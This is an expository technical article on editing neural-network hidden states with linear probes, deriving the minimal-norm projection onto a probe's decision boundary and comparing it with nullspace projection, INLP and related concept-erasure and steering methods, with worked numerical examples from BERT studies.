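# Minimal-norm projection of a hidden state onto a linear probe's decision boundary

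## Hidden states, linear probes and decision boundaries

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry information about some concept, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, or whether a chest X-ray shows a fracture. The classifier divides the space of possible activations with a flat boundary, with one side for each value of the concept. Minimal-norm projection moves an activation vector the shortest possible distance to that boundary, where the probe's score favours neither value. The "norm" is the length of this move. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use this edit and several similar ones to test whether a network relies on the information that a probe finds.

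The running example comes from *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023), which studies BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of the gap. Hao and Linzen gave it sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". The right answer is "is", because the subject is "author", even though "teachers" is closer to the gap. The concept in this example is the grammatical number of the subject. BERT is small and old by present standards, but much of the experimental work on these edits used it, and the geometry is the same in a larger model.

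### Hidden states

BERT processes a sentence in a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state and written h, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The base version of BERT has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in 768-dimensional space. The example sentence has eight words, counting the gap, so each layer has at least eight such points.

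Each layer computes its states from those of the layer below, mixing information between positions. The state at the gap starts with no information about authors or teachers, but it can therefore encode the subject's number in higher layers. Hao and Linzen found number encoded at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last, with the encoding more scattered in between. Identifying a hidden state therefore requires specifying both a layer and a position. In the running example, the position is the gap.

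### The probe and its boundary

Alain and Bengio introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they observed that the classes became steadily easier to separate with a flat boundary in deeper layers. To build a probe for number, a researcher runs many sentences through BERT, stores the hidden state at the chosen layer and position for each, and labels it 0 if the subject is singular and 1 if it is plural. Hao and Linzen used balanced sets of 4,000 states. The researcher then fits two things to the labelled states: a weight vector w, with one weight for each of the 768 numbers, and a single number b, the bias. BERT's own parameters stay fixed. The score

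w·h + b

multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. This score is the probe logit. With the labels above, a positive logit means "plural" and a negative one "singular".

Logistic regression, a common way of fitting the probe, turns the logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and chooses w and b to maximise the probability of the training labels. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Other researchers fit a linear support vector machine, which outputs a score instead of a probability, but the predicted class still changes at zero. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains a separate logistic-regression probe at every layer, after standardising each activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Editing the raw hidden state with such a probe requires first converting w and b back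 to raw units, by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its activation and adjusting the bias to match. Otherwise, the distances below will be measured in standardised space.

A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports 93.5% for a probe that predicts named-entity labels from BERT's states, but always guessing the most common label gives 86.1%. If subjects and nearby nouns mostly agree in number in the training sentences, a probe can also score well by picking up the number of the wrong noun, and it would then fail on the sentence about the author and the teachers. To avoid this in the probes they used to check their edits, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, selected sentences in which the numbers of the two nouns were statistically independent.

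The decision boundary is the set of all states whose probe logit is zero. Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of 768, so that every state were a dot on a sheet of paper. The dots for plural subjects lie mostly towards the upper right, those for singular subjects lie mostly towards the lower left, and the boundary is a slanted straight line between them. The weight vector w is an arrow at right angles to this line, pointing to the plural side. Changing the bias b shifts the line without turning it. Without a bias, the line would have to pass through the origin, and some datasets can be separated perfectly only by a line with a bias, according to lecture notes from McGill University. In 768 dimensions, the line becomes a hyperplane of 767 dimensions. A state can move in any of those 767 directions without changing its logit.

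The right angle follows from the definition. If h₁ and h₂ both lie on the boundary, then w·h₁ + b and w·h₂ + b are both zero, and subtracting one from the other gives w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0. So w is perpendicular to every direction that stays within the boundary. The distance of a state from the boundary comes out of the same reasoning. Take any point x₀ on the boundary, for which w·x₀ = −b, and ask how much of the step from x₀ to h runs along w. The answer, with ‖w‖ for the length of w, is

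s = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖.

This is the signed distance. Its magnitude is the state's distance from the boundary, and its sign indicates which side the state is on.

Let w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and b = −5. The state h = (2, 1) has the logit 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and the signed distance 1, so it lies one unit into the plural side. The origin has the logit −5 and the signed distance −1, so it lies on the singular side. This matters because some methods of removing a concept move states towards the origin along w without accounting for the bias. Dividing w and b by ten leaves the line where it was, with (2, 1) still one unit away, but lowers that state's logit from 5 to 0.5 and its probability of "plural" from 99.3% to about 62%. A high probability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the boundary is far away. The signed distance s determines how far a state must move to reach it.

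### Putting an edited state back

A probe alone shows that researchers can decode a concept from BERT's hidden states, but not that the later layers use it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) starts from the premise that a network may leave decodable information unused. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing the hidden state and observing the output.

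The procedure, which Canby and colleagues call causal probing, interrupts the forward pass, the computation from the input through all the layers to the prediction. A researcher runs BERT on the sentence as usual up to the chosen layer, then replaces the hidden state at the gap with a version edited using w and b. The remaining layers process the edited state, and the researcher compares the resulting probabilities of "is" and "are" with those from the unedited run. The sentence and the network are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output must come from the edit.

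Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, edited hidden states one layer at a time in sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy", using probes for whether a word belongs to the relative clause. They divided the probability of the wrong verb by the summed probabilities of "is" and "are", so a value of 0.5 means the two verbs are equally likely. This ratio ignores every other word, so an edit could damage the state enough to make both verbs improbable, and the ratio might still look normal. Elazar and colleagues, who studied word prediction generally, also measured how far the whole distribution over the vocabulary had shifted.

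The experimenter must choose how many hidden states to edit. If only the state at the gap changes, the layer's other states, including the one at "author", keep their original values, and later layers can still get the subject's number from them. Hao and Linzen tested edits at a single position and at all positions.

A change in the output is evidence that the network uses what the edit altered, but almost any large enough change to a hidden state will do some damage. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared removing the directions their probes had found with removing the same number of random directions. For coarse part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), removing the 264 probe directions cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random ones cut it only to 89.7%. The comparison is much less clear for syntactic dependency labels. Removing the probe directions,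 which took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, cut accuracy to 7.1%, but random removal on that scale also cut it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues still count dependency information as important for word prediction, though the five-point gap seems weak support for that. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the random control as one of four checks in the method, along with a test of whether performance recovers when the removed information is explicitly given back to the network.

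An unchanged output is less conclusive than a changed one, because the later layers may have had a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns against treating unchanged performance as proof that the model did not use the information.

### Three aims for an edit

People who edit hidden states with a probe may want any of three different results, but they tend to describe all of them as "removing" or "neutralising" a concept.

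The least ambitious aim is to bring the probe's logit for one state to zero, so that neither class is favored. The state at the gap in the author sentence has a negative logit, and the shortest edit that brings it to zero is a perpendicular step of length |s| onto the boundary, to h − s·w/‖w‖. This leaves all other states unchanged, and a second probe, fitted with different data or by a different method, might still easily classify the edited state as singular.

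Erasing the concept means applying a single rule to the states of all sentences, singular and plural, so that no probe of the given kind can be trained to predict number better than a constant guess. Neutralizing one probe is usually not enough, because a new probe fitted to the edited states will use other directions that still carry the information. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly fitted probes and removed the directions they used. For the yes-or-no property of whether a word begins a phrase, they removed 36 directions before their probes fell to within a point of the majority baseline. The criterion also differs slightly from a logit of zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. If 70% of the subjects are singular, a probe with no information about number should assign singular a probability of about 70%. The two criteria match only when the classes are balanced.

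The third possibility is a counterfactual edit, which should make the state encode the opposite value. BERT would then process "author" as plural and give "are" a higher probability than "is". Canby and colleagues distinguish this edit from removal by the output an independent probe should give afterwards. After a removal, the probe should assign equal probability to "singular" and "plural", whereas after a counterfactual edit to plural it should assign all the probability to "plural". They add that the counterfactual state has a counterpart in natural language, since a singular subject can be replaced with its plural, but no English noun has its number deleted. (The form "sheep" leaves the number open, but the noun does not lack one.) A state without number may therefore be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

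In the verb test, accuracy can in principle distinguish reversing the number information from erasing it. Hao and Linzen count a fall from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as a successful reversal, because BERT then picks the wrong verb almost every time. If accuracy falls to about 50%, they conclude only that the edit has erased the number information.

Someone who wants to control a network usually wants to reverse the probe's prediction. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who corrects an X-ray classifier's incorrect finding and expects the diagnosis to change accordingly. The method is to train a probe, search for the activation vector closest to the original for which the probe agrees with the corrected value, and pass that vector through the rest of the network. The result depends on how agreement is defined. If the probe only has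 to stop contradicting the correction, the closest such vector lies on the decision boundary. If the probe has to output a probability of exactly 1, no vector qualifies, because a sigmoid never reaches 1. Laguna and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the probe's error and the distance moved, and the weight determines how far past the boundary the edit goes.

Projecting a hidden state onto the probe's decision boundary is the smallest edit that stops the probe from classifying the state as singular. By construction, the result is a tie between singular and plural, so the edit need not make BERT produce the plural verb "are". *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a harmless version of this problem in computing minimal changes that make an image classifier err. The method often stopped on the boundary itself, so the final change was multiplied by 1.02 to cross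 it. The extra two per cent is enough when the label depends only on the sign of a score. BERT's later layers apply no such cut-off to the probe's logit, so a state two per cent past the boundary is nearly the same input to them as a state on it.

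## Computing the nearest point on the boundary

Let h′ stand for the edited state. The task is to make ‖h′ − h‖², the squared length of the move, as small as possible while keeping w·h′ + b = 0. (The nearest point is the same whether or not one squares the length, and the square is easier to differentiate.) The standard tool for minimising a quantity under a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown μ that ties the condition to the quantity:

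‖h′ − h‖² + μ(w·h′ + b).

At the minimum, the derivative of this expression with respect to h′ is zero, so 2(h′ − h) + μw = 0. The state therefore moves along w, by −(μ/2)w. Putting h′ = h − (μ/2)w into the boundary condition gives w·h + b = (μ/2)‖w‖², which determines μ. The result is

h′ = h − (w·h + b) w / ‖w‖².

In terms of the signed distance s, this is h − s·w/‖w‖.

With w = (3, 4) and b = −5 as before, the state h = (3, 4) has logit 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Since w has length 5, the state lies 20/5 = 4 units from the boundary. The formula subtracts 20/25 = 0.8 times w from h, which gives h′ = (0.6, 0.8). The logit there is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

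A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that no shorter edit exists, but Pythagoras' theorem does. Let g be any other point on the boundary. The move from h to g splits into a move from h to h′, which runs along w, and a move from h′ to g, which stays within the boundary and is therefore perpendicular to w. So

‖g − h‖² = ‖h′ − h‖² + ‖g − h′‖²,

and the last term is zero only if g is h′ itself. In the example, one could also reach the boundary by changing only the second number of h, from 4 to −1. That move is 5 units long, and it ends 3 units from (0.6, 0.8), so the three points form a right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5.

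Multiplying w and b by the same non-zero number c does not change the edit. The logit and w are each multiplied by c, and ‖w‖² is multiplied by c², so the factors cancel. This holds even when c is negative, which swaps the labels "singular" and "plural". Two probes with the same boundary therefore produce the same edit.

### Stopping short and going further

An experimenter may want to move a state part of the way to the boundary, or past it. Multiplying the step by a number t, the step factor, covers all these cases:

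h(t) = h − t(w·h + b) w / ‖w‖².

The logit of h(t) is (1 − t) times the original logit, so it halves at t = 0.5 and reaches zero at t = 1, where the state is on the boundary. At t = 2 the state reaches its mirror image across the boundary, which is close to what the counterfactual method AlterRep does. For h = (3, 4), the mirror image is (−1.8, −2.4), with a logit of −20. Setting t = 1.02, the factor DeepFool uses, would give a logit of −0.4.

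The step factor t scales each move by the state's distance from the boundary, so the same t moves different states by different amounts. At t = 1, (3, 4) moves 4 units, whereas (2, 1), which is closer to the boundary, moves 1. Many steering methods instead add the same vector to every state, which would carry some states far past the boundary and leave others short of it.

One can also aim for a particular logit c. The condition becomes w·h′ + b = c, and the same derivation gives

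h′ = h − (w·h + b − c) w / ‖w‖².

To bring a logistic probe to the probability p, the target logit is c = ln(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for steering language models with logistic probes, computes at each layer the smallest step along a given direction that brings the probe's probability to 0.9999 (a logit of about 9.21), or to 0.0001 (about −9.21) for steering away from the concept. Reaching the lower target along w takes a move of 5.84 units from (3, 4) and 2.84 units from (2, 1), so the step factors are 1.46 and 2.84. The same target probability therefore gives different step factors for different states, except at p = 0.5, where t is 1 for every state.

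A target other than 0.5 also makes the edit depend on the scale of w and b. If we divide both by ten, (3, 4) has to move more than 22 units to reach a probability of 0.0001. Penalizing large weights during training can shrink a probe in this way. If a researcher aims for 0.9999, the distance the state moves therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which has little to do with how the network encodes the concept.

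### Moving only the states that need it

A target probability can also serve as a limit. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) uses linear probes to keep language models from writing toxic or otherwise unwanted text. To control toxicity, it computes the probe's probability of toxicity at each controlled layer as the model generates each token, and edits the state only if that probability exceeds a threshold p.

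The permitted states form a half-space bounded by the plane where the logit equals ln(p/(1 − p)). If h is already in it, no edit is needed. Otherwise, the nearest permitted state lies on the plane, because a straight path from h to any point beyond the plane crosses it at a closer point. The edit is then the projection with target logit ln(p/(1 − p)). Cheng and Amo Alonso also let the user specify a range of probabilities. The permitted states then fill the slab between two parallel planes, and a state outside the slab moves to the nearer plane.

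The method computes the edits one layer at a time, so each edit is the smallest for its own layer, but their total may not be the smallest possible. An edit at layer 8 changes the state that arrives at layer 9, which makes minimizing the total over all layers a much harder problem with no formula for its solution.

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, editing all layers after the eighth. The probes' scores fell within the requested range after the edit, as the algebra guarantees. Lowering the range steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative continuations but did not eliminate them, even at extreme settings. Switching the output from English to Spanish worked best. With a limit of 0.005 on the probability of English, a separate classifier gave the continuations an average probability of being Spanish of 0.987 for Llama-3-8B, 0.988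 for Mistral-7B and 0.913 for Gemma-2-2b. On prompts made of computer code, which differed from the probes' training data, the average for Gemma fell to 0.287.

The edit had much less effect when Cheng and Amo Alonso applied it only at the middle layer. The average probability of Spanish was then 0.783 for Llama, 0.574 for Mistral and 0.456 for Gemma. Half the test prompts were already in Spanish, so the edit may have had almost no effect on Gemma. Satisfying one layer's probe evidently only weakly constrains what the model writes.

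They also state that controlling the hidden state would guarantee control of the text if the probe gave every possible hidden state the same score as the remaining layers and the text classifier combined. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. A linear function would have to reproduce the rest of the network, including in regions where the probe had no training data.

### Several probes at once

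An experimenter may want to set several concepts together, such as the number and the tense of a verb. Let W be a matrix whose rows are the probes' weight vectors, and let b and c now be lists of their biases and target logits. The condition is Wh′ + b = c. With one Lagrange multiplier per probe, the derivation gives a move that combines the weight vectors:

h′ = h − W⁺(Wh + b − c).

Here W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which equals Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ when the weight vectors are linearly independent. To change one concept without changing the others, one sets the other targets to their current logits.

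Projecting onto the boundaries one after another usually gives the wrong answer. In the running example, a second probe with weight vector (1, 0) and no bias would have the vertical axis as its boundary. Projecting (3, 4) onto the first boundary gives (0.6, 0.8), and projecting that onto the second gives (0, 0.8), where the first logit is −1.8 instead of zero. The joint formula gives (0, 1.25), where both logits are zero. Successive projections work only if the weight vectors are perpendicular. If two probes have parallel boundaries that don't coincide, no state lies on both, and the pseudoinverse returns a compromise that lies on neither.

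LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that edits hidden states, is a case of this formula. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that its edit is the smallest one that gives the state chosen values along a set of learned directions. Because these directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, the pseudoinverse reduces to the transpose. The target values are a learned function of the state.

The formula also applies to regression probes, which Emneby and colleagues study. These probes predict one or more numbers instead of a class, so they have no decision boundary. The smallest edit that shifts the predictions by δ adds W⁺δ to the state. When the probe predicts several numbers, Emneby and colleagues treat the space spanned by its weight vectors as the counterpart of a single probe direction.

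### Other ways of measuring length

So far, "smallest" has meant smallest in Euclidean length. This is one possible measure of size, and it counts a change of 0.1 equally in each of a state's 768 numbers. But if one number varies between −50 and 50 across sentences and another between −0.5 and 0.5, a change of 0.1 is negligible in the first and substantial in the second.

A symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues can assign different costs to different directions. One then minimises (h′ − h)ᵀM(h′ − h) under the same boundary condition. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2M(h′ − h) + μw = 0, so the state moves along M⁻¹w instead of w:

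h′ = h − (w·h + b) M⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w).

Suppose the norm weights changes to the second coordinate four times as heavily as changes to the first. The weights are squared in M, so its diagonal entries are 1 and 16. Then M⁻¹w = (3, 0.25), and the state (3, 4) moves to (−3, 3.5). This point is on the same boundary, since −9 + 14 − 5 = 0, but the move is mostly in the first coordinate and has a Euclidean length of about 6. Every choice of M yields a state with a probe logit of zero, but later layers may respond differently to each state. LEACE, a concept erasure method, is also a projection in a norm of this kind.

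*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) raises a more basic objection to moving along w. A probe's weight vector maps states to numbers, so it belongs to the dual space rather than the space of states. Adding it directly to a state tacitly assumes that the Euclidean norm is the right one, and may accidentally change other concepts. The paper instead proposes dual steering, which adds the probe vector in the dual space. If a smooth map connects the two spaces, a small dual step moves the state along M⁻¹w, where M is the matrix of the map's derivatives at the current state. The objection seems right, since nothing in a probe's training determines M. But someone who only wants to reach the decision boundary can use any M, and the Euclidean choice is at least easy to state and reproduce.

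### Searching for the edit numerically

Laguna and colleagues also start from the problem of finding the smallest change to the hidden state, with the constraint that the probe must output the desired concept values, such as a doctor's corrections to an X-ray classifier's findings. With a sigmoid probe, a desired value of 0.5 would give the nearest point on the decision boundary, but their experiments use 0 and 1, which a sigmoid never reaches.

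They therefore minimise the distance plus λ times the probe's error. Starting from the original state, they take repeated gradient steps with Adam, a common optimisation algorithm, until the state hardly changes or they reach a maximum number of steps. This search also works for nonlinear probes, which have no projection formula.

For one linear probe, pencil and paper show where the search should end. Suppose the desired value is 0 ("singular"), the error is the usual cross-entropy, −ln(1 − σ(z)), and the distance is Euclidean. Each unit moved along −w adds 1 to the distance and reduces the weighted error at a rate of λ‖w‖σ(z). The two balance where

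σ(z) = 1/(λ‖w‖).

In the running example, ‖w‖ is 5. With λ = 0.8, the default in the experiments, the state (3, 4) stops about 0.2 units past the boundary, where the probe's probability of "plural" is 0.25. The step factor is then about 1.05. With λ = 0.4, the state stops exactly on the boundary. With λ = 0.2, the balance would require a probability of 1, so the state doesn't move. The result for a given λ also depends on the length of the probe's weight vector. Squaring the distance made no difference in the constrained problem, but here, with λ = 0.8, it would make the state stop about halfway to the boundary. Settings that may look like technicalities can therefore determine which side of the boundary the edited state lands on.

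In one illustration, an image classifier mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter. A user corrects several attributes, such as "fierce" and "timid", and the edited state yields the right animal. Correcting attributes through linear probes improved an ordinary network's predictions across the test images in the same dataset, which has 85 attributes and 50 species, and on synthetic data. Larger values of λ gave larger improvements, but on the synthetic data, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4, still below the default of 0.8, put many edited states outside the region that the original states occupied.

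The choice of distance also mattered. When Laguna and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two states, correcting the attributes slightly reduced accuracy on the animal images, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance).

On two sets of chest X-rays, the edits did not improve the ordinary networks' predictions. The probes were weaker there, with an average area under the curve of 0.743 for one set, compared with 0.991 for the animals. Weak probes can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of edit improved predictions after Laguna and colleagues retrained only the layers above the edit to predict well from edited states. They left the hidden states and the probe unchanged. The retrained networks also did better than concept bottleneck models, which predict from the concepts alone. The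 original later layers had apparently made little use of the directions in which the edits moved the states.

### Errors that miss the boundary

Given a linear probe and a target logit, the edit takes a line or two of code, but it is easy to leave out the bias. For a probe with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the formula h − (w·h)w/‖w‖² moves the state (3, 4) to the origin, where the logit is −5, so the state overshoots the boundary by one unit. The edited state's logit equals b wherever the state started. LiSeCo's formula has no separate bias term, so anyone who fits a probe with a bias has to add it before using the formula.

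A related mistake is to apply a probe trained on standardised activations directly to raw ones. Suppose the two numbers in the example have means of 1 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The standardised probe then has the weight vector (3, 8) and a bias of 0. Applied to the raw state (3, 4), it gives a logit of 41 instead of 20, and the projection ends at about (1.32, −0.49), where the correct logit is about −3 rather than 0. Standardising the state, projecting it and converting the result back reaches the right boundary. This makes the move the shortest in standardised units, which is equivalent to choosing a diagonal M whose entries are one over each squared standard deviation.

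Copying a published formula can also introduce errors. The main text of LiSeCo correctly uses the inverse of the sigmoid to convert the maximum permitted probability into a target logit, but the theorem in its appendix uses the sigmoid itself. For a maximum probability of 0.005, the correct target logit is about −5.3. The appendix formula gives about 0.5, at which the probe still assigns the unwanted attribute a probability of 62%.

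A subtler problem is that, because of rounding, the stored point is rarely exactly on the boundary. Large models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. It rounds (0.6, 0.8) to roughly (0.6016, 0.8008), which has a logit of about 0.008. The state (2, 1) should move to (1.4, 0.2), but the stored version has a logit of about −0.004. A program that checks only the sign of the logit would label the first state plural and the second singular, although both began as plural and the edit was meant to put both on the boundary. The probe's accuracy on edited states therefore reflects rounding errors and the code's rule for ties. Cheng and Amo Alonso note that numerical error makes it impossible to guarantee one exact value, and they used ranges 0.02 wide in their experiments. For boundary projection, a sensible check is whether each edited logit is tiny compared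 with the original, or whether the probability is within a small tolerance of 0.5.

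## Removing a probe direction from every state by nullspace projection

Leaving out the bias is a mistake only if the goal is to reach the decision boundary. A widely used family of edits leaves it out on purpose. Nullspace projection subtracts (w·h)w/‖w‖² from every state, which deletes the component along w and keeps everything perpendicular to it. With I for the identity matrix, the edited state is Ph, where

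P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖².

The nullspace of w is the set of states with w·h = 0, a hyperplane through the origin parallel to the decision boundary. The multiples of w form the row space, so called because a probe with several weight vectors has them as the rows of a matrix. Every state is the sum of a part in the row space and a part in the nullspace, and the projection keeps only the nullspace part. With w = (3, 4), the state (2, 1) splits into (1.2, 1.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and the projection keeps (0.8, −0.6).

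Boundary projection subtracts (w·h + b)w/‖w‖² instead, so its result is

h′ = Ph − b·w/‖w‖².

The two edits therefore differ by a constant vector, the same for every state. Its length, |b|/‖w‖, is the distance from the origin to the boundary. With b = −5, this vector is (0.6, 0.8). Nullspace projection sends (3, 4) to (0, 0), and adding (0.6, 0.8) puts the state on the boundary. If b is zero, the two edits are the same.

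Nullspace projection sets w·h′ to 0 for every state, and boundary projection sets it to −b, so neither leaves any variation along w for a probe to use. But nullspace projection gives every state a logit of b, here −5, so this probe assigns a 99.3% probability to "singular" for every subject.

Both edits change the distance between two states equally, because subtracting one state from the other cancels the constant. For example, the states (3, 4) and (2, 1) are about 3.16 apart before either edit and 1 apart afterwards. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proves that the distance between two states changes by no more than the difference between their components along w, which is 3 here.

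The literature often treats nullspace projection and boundary projection as the same edit. A diagram in the same paper labels the decision boundary as the nullspace, but the two coincide only when the probe has no bias. *Shielded Representations* (2023) starts from a loss equal to half the squared logit. For a linear probe, one gradient step of size 1/‖w‖² on this loss subtracts (w·h + b)w/‖w‖². This is boundary projection, but the paper equates it with nullspace projection. Its method, IGBP, repeats the step with neural-network probes, whose boundaries are curved, so each step only approximates a projection.

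### When the constant matters

A new linear probe trained on the edited states can absorb the constant into its bias, and so can a later linear layer if the researcher retrains it. But in causal probing the later layers stay frozen, and their weights were fitted to the values that w·h had during training. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1), where h₁ and h₂ are the state's two components. It outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 0.4 for (0.6, 0.8). The constant has no effect on the next layer only if all of that layer's weight vectors are perpendicular to w.

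*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that setting a component to zero can push states outside the range the network normally receives. The network's loss then rises, and the deleted direction looks important even if a more typical constant would have done little harm. The paper therefore replaces the component with its average over a dataset. With h̄ for the mean state, the edit is

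h′ = Ph + (h̄ − Ph̄).

Replacing a state's component along the probe direction with the mean component is equivalent to subtracting the mean state, applying nullspace projection and adding the mean state back. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constant of the same form when the mean state isn't zero. In a dataset whose mean state is (2, 1), the edit sends (3, 4) to (1.2, 1.6), where the logit is 5. Zeroing the component, projecting onto the boundary and substituting the mean give logits of −5, 0 and 5, although all three delete the same information. Mean replacement puts states on the boundary only if the mean state is on it.

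*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that fixing feature maps at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at the mean in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Zero may be a common value for a feature map in such networks, but there is no reason to expect it to be typical along an arbitrary probe direction in BERT. Someone who edits a frozen network should probably try more than one constant before attributing the effect to the deleted information.

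### Why one probe is not enough

An example dataset has equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, whose states average (0, −2) and (6, 0) respectively. Across all the states, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 4, the second has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. Linear regression with labels −1 for singular and 1 for plural gives the weight vector (3, 4)/16 and the bias −5/16, which define the same boundary as in the running example. The second coordinate gets the larger weight because it varies less overall, even though the class averages differ less on it.

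Nullspace projection makes this probe useless. But the class averages, which were 6.3 apart, are still 3.6 apart along the direction (4, −3), and a new probe can use that difference. Ravfogel and colleagues want the states to be linearly guarded, meaning that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. To get there, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method they propose, repeats the deletion:

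1. Fit a linear probe to the states, with weight vector w₁.
2. Delete the component along w₁ from every state.
3. Fit a new probe to the projected states, with weight vector w₂, and delete the component along w₂ as well.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label, or until a fixed number of rounds is up.

The weight vectors come out perpendicular to each other. In gradient training, each example changes the weights by a multiple of its own state. If w₂ starts at zero, it ends up as a sum of multiples of projected states. These are all perpendicular to w₁, so w₂ is too. The projections then combine into

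P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ/‖w₁‖² − w₂w₂ᵀ/‖w₂‖² − …

When the probes' weight vectors are orthogonal, the projections can be applied in any order, and the result lies in the nullspace of every probe. Their combined row space is the span of all the weight vectors. In practice, other training procedures can produce weight vectors that are not exactly orthogonal, and rounding errors accumulate over many multiplied projections. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore recompute P from the combined row space in each round.

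INLP does not use the probes' biases. Because the probe directions are perpendicular, subtracting bᵢwᵢ/‖wᵢ‖² from the projected state for each probe would put it on all the decision boundaries at once.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector. They labelled words as male-biased, female-biased or neutral by their position along the difference between "he" and "she". A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. The choice of directions also mattered. Ten rounds of INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds, because INLP targets only what a linear classifier can use.

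Guardedness also describes a dataset as a whole, so gender might be unpredictable across a collection of biographies but still predictable among the nurses. In their fairness experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's probe on the members of one randomly chosen class, such as a single profession.

### Exhaustive or selective removal

Each further round deletes more of the concept, along with whatever else the network stores in the same direction. In their study of relative clauses, Ravfogel and colleagues stopped at eight directions and called this a trade-off between exhaustivity and selectivity. They point out that 768 rounds on BERT would make the row space equal to the entire space, which contains everything the states encode as well as the concept.

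*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) quantifies how deleting a direction affects a feature that overlaps with it. Let u be the feature's direction and v the deleted direction, both of length 1, with dot product ρ. Deleting v shrinks u to length √(1 − ρ²). For example, nullspace projection along (3, 4) shrinks a feature stored along (1, 0) to 0.8 of its length, because ρ is 0.6. An oblique projection can delete v and leave u intact, but it must stretch some other direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). The minimum factor is 1.25 in this example and about 7 when ρ is 0.99.

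A probe for several classes has one weight vector per class, and the number of deleted directions grows quickly. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* reports 779 INLP projections for a set of 41 syntactic dependency labels. A state has only 768 dimensions, so the deleted directions can't all have been independent. The same number of random projections damaged word prediction even more, which makes it hard to attribute the damage from INLP to the loss of dependency information.

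Stopping INLP early risks removing too little to change the model's output. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) used INLP on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The test sentences depended on two known features, but for several models, deleting either or both barely changed accuracy. They suspect that INLP had removed too little of these high-dimensional states to affect the answer, even though the accuracy of the probes for the features had fallen to about the majority baseline.

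### Searching for the smallest subspace

INLP deletes the direction that the best current probe uses, which need not be the direction whose loss would hurt all linear probes most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the latter. They set up a game between a predictor with weights θ, which minimises the prediction error, and an opponent that deletes k directions to maximise it:

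min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g(θ·Phₙ)).

Here yₙ is the label of state hₙ, ℓ measures the error, and g converts the score into a prediction (for logistic regression, g is the sigmoid). P ranges over projections that remove k directions, and the experimenter should choose the smallest k that removes all the information about the label that the predictor can use.

For linear regression, the game has an exact solution with k = 1. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the states, and y the list of labels, both with their means subtracted. The direction to delete is Xᵀy, the covariance between the states and the labels, so

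P = I − Xᵀy yᵀX/(yᵀXXᵀy).

The remaining error then equals the variance of the labels, as it would if the predictor always guessed their mean.

In the dataset above, Xᵀy points along (6, 2), the difference between the two class averages. Removing that direction moves both averages to (0.6, −1.8), so the concept is linearly guarded after one step. INLP first removes the direction of the regression weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which is (3, 4), and then needs a second round to remove (4, −3). Because the states have only two dimensions, removing both directions sends every state to the origin. INLP does find the optimal directions for some other objectives, including partial least squares, which maximizes covariance with the labels.

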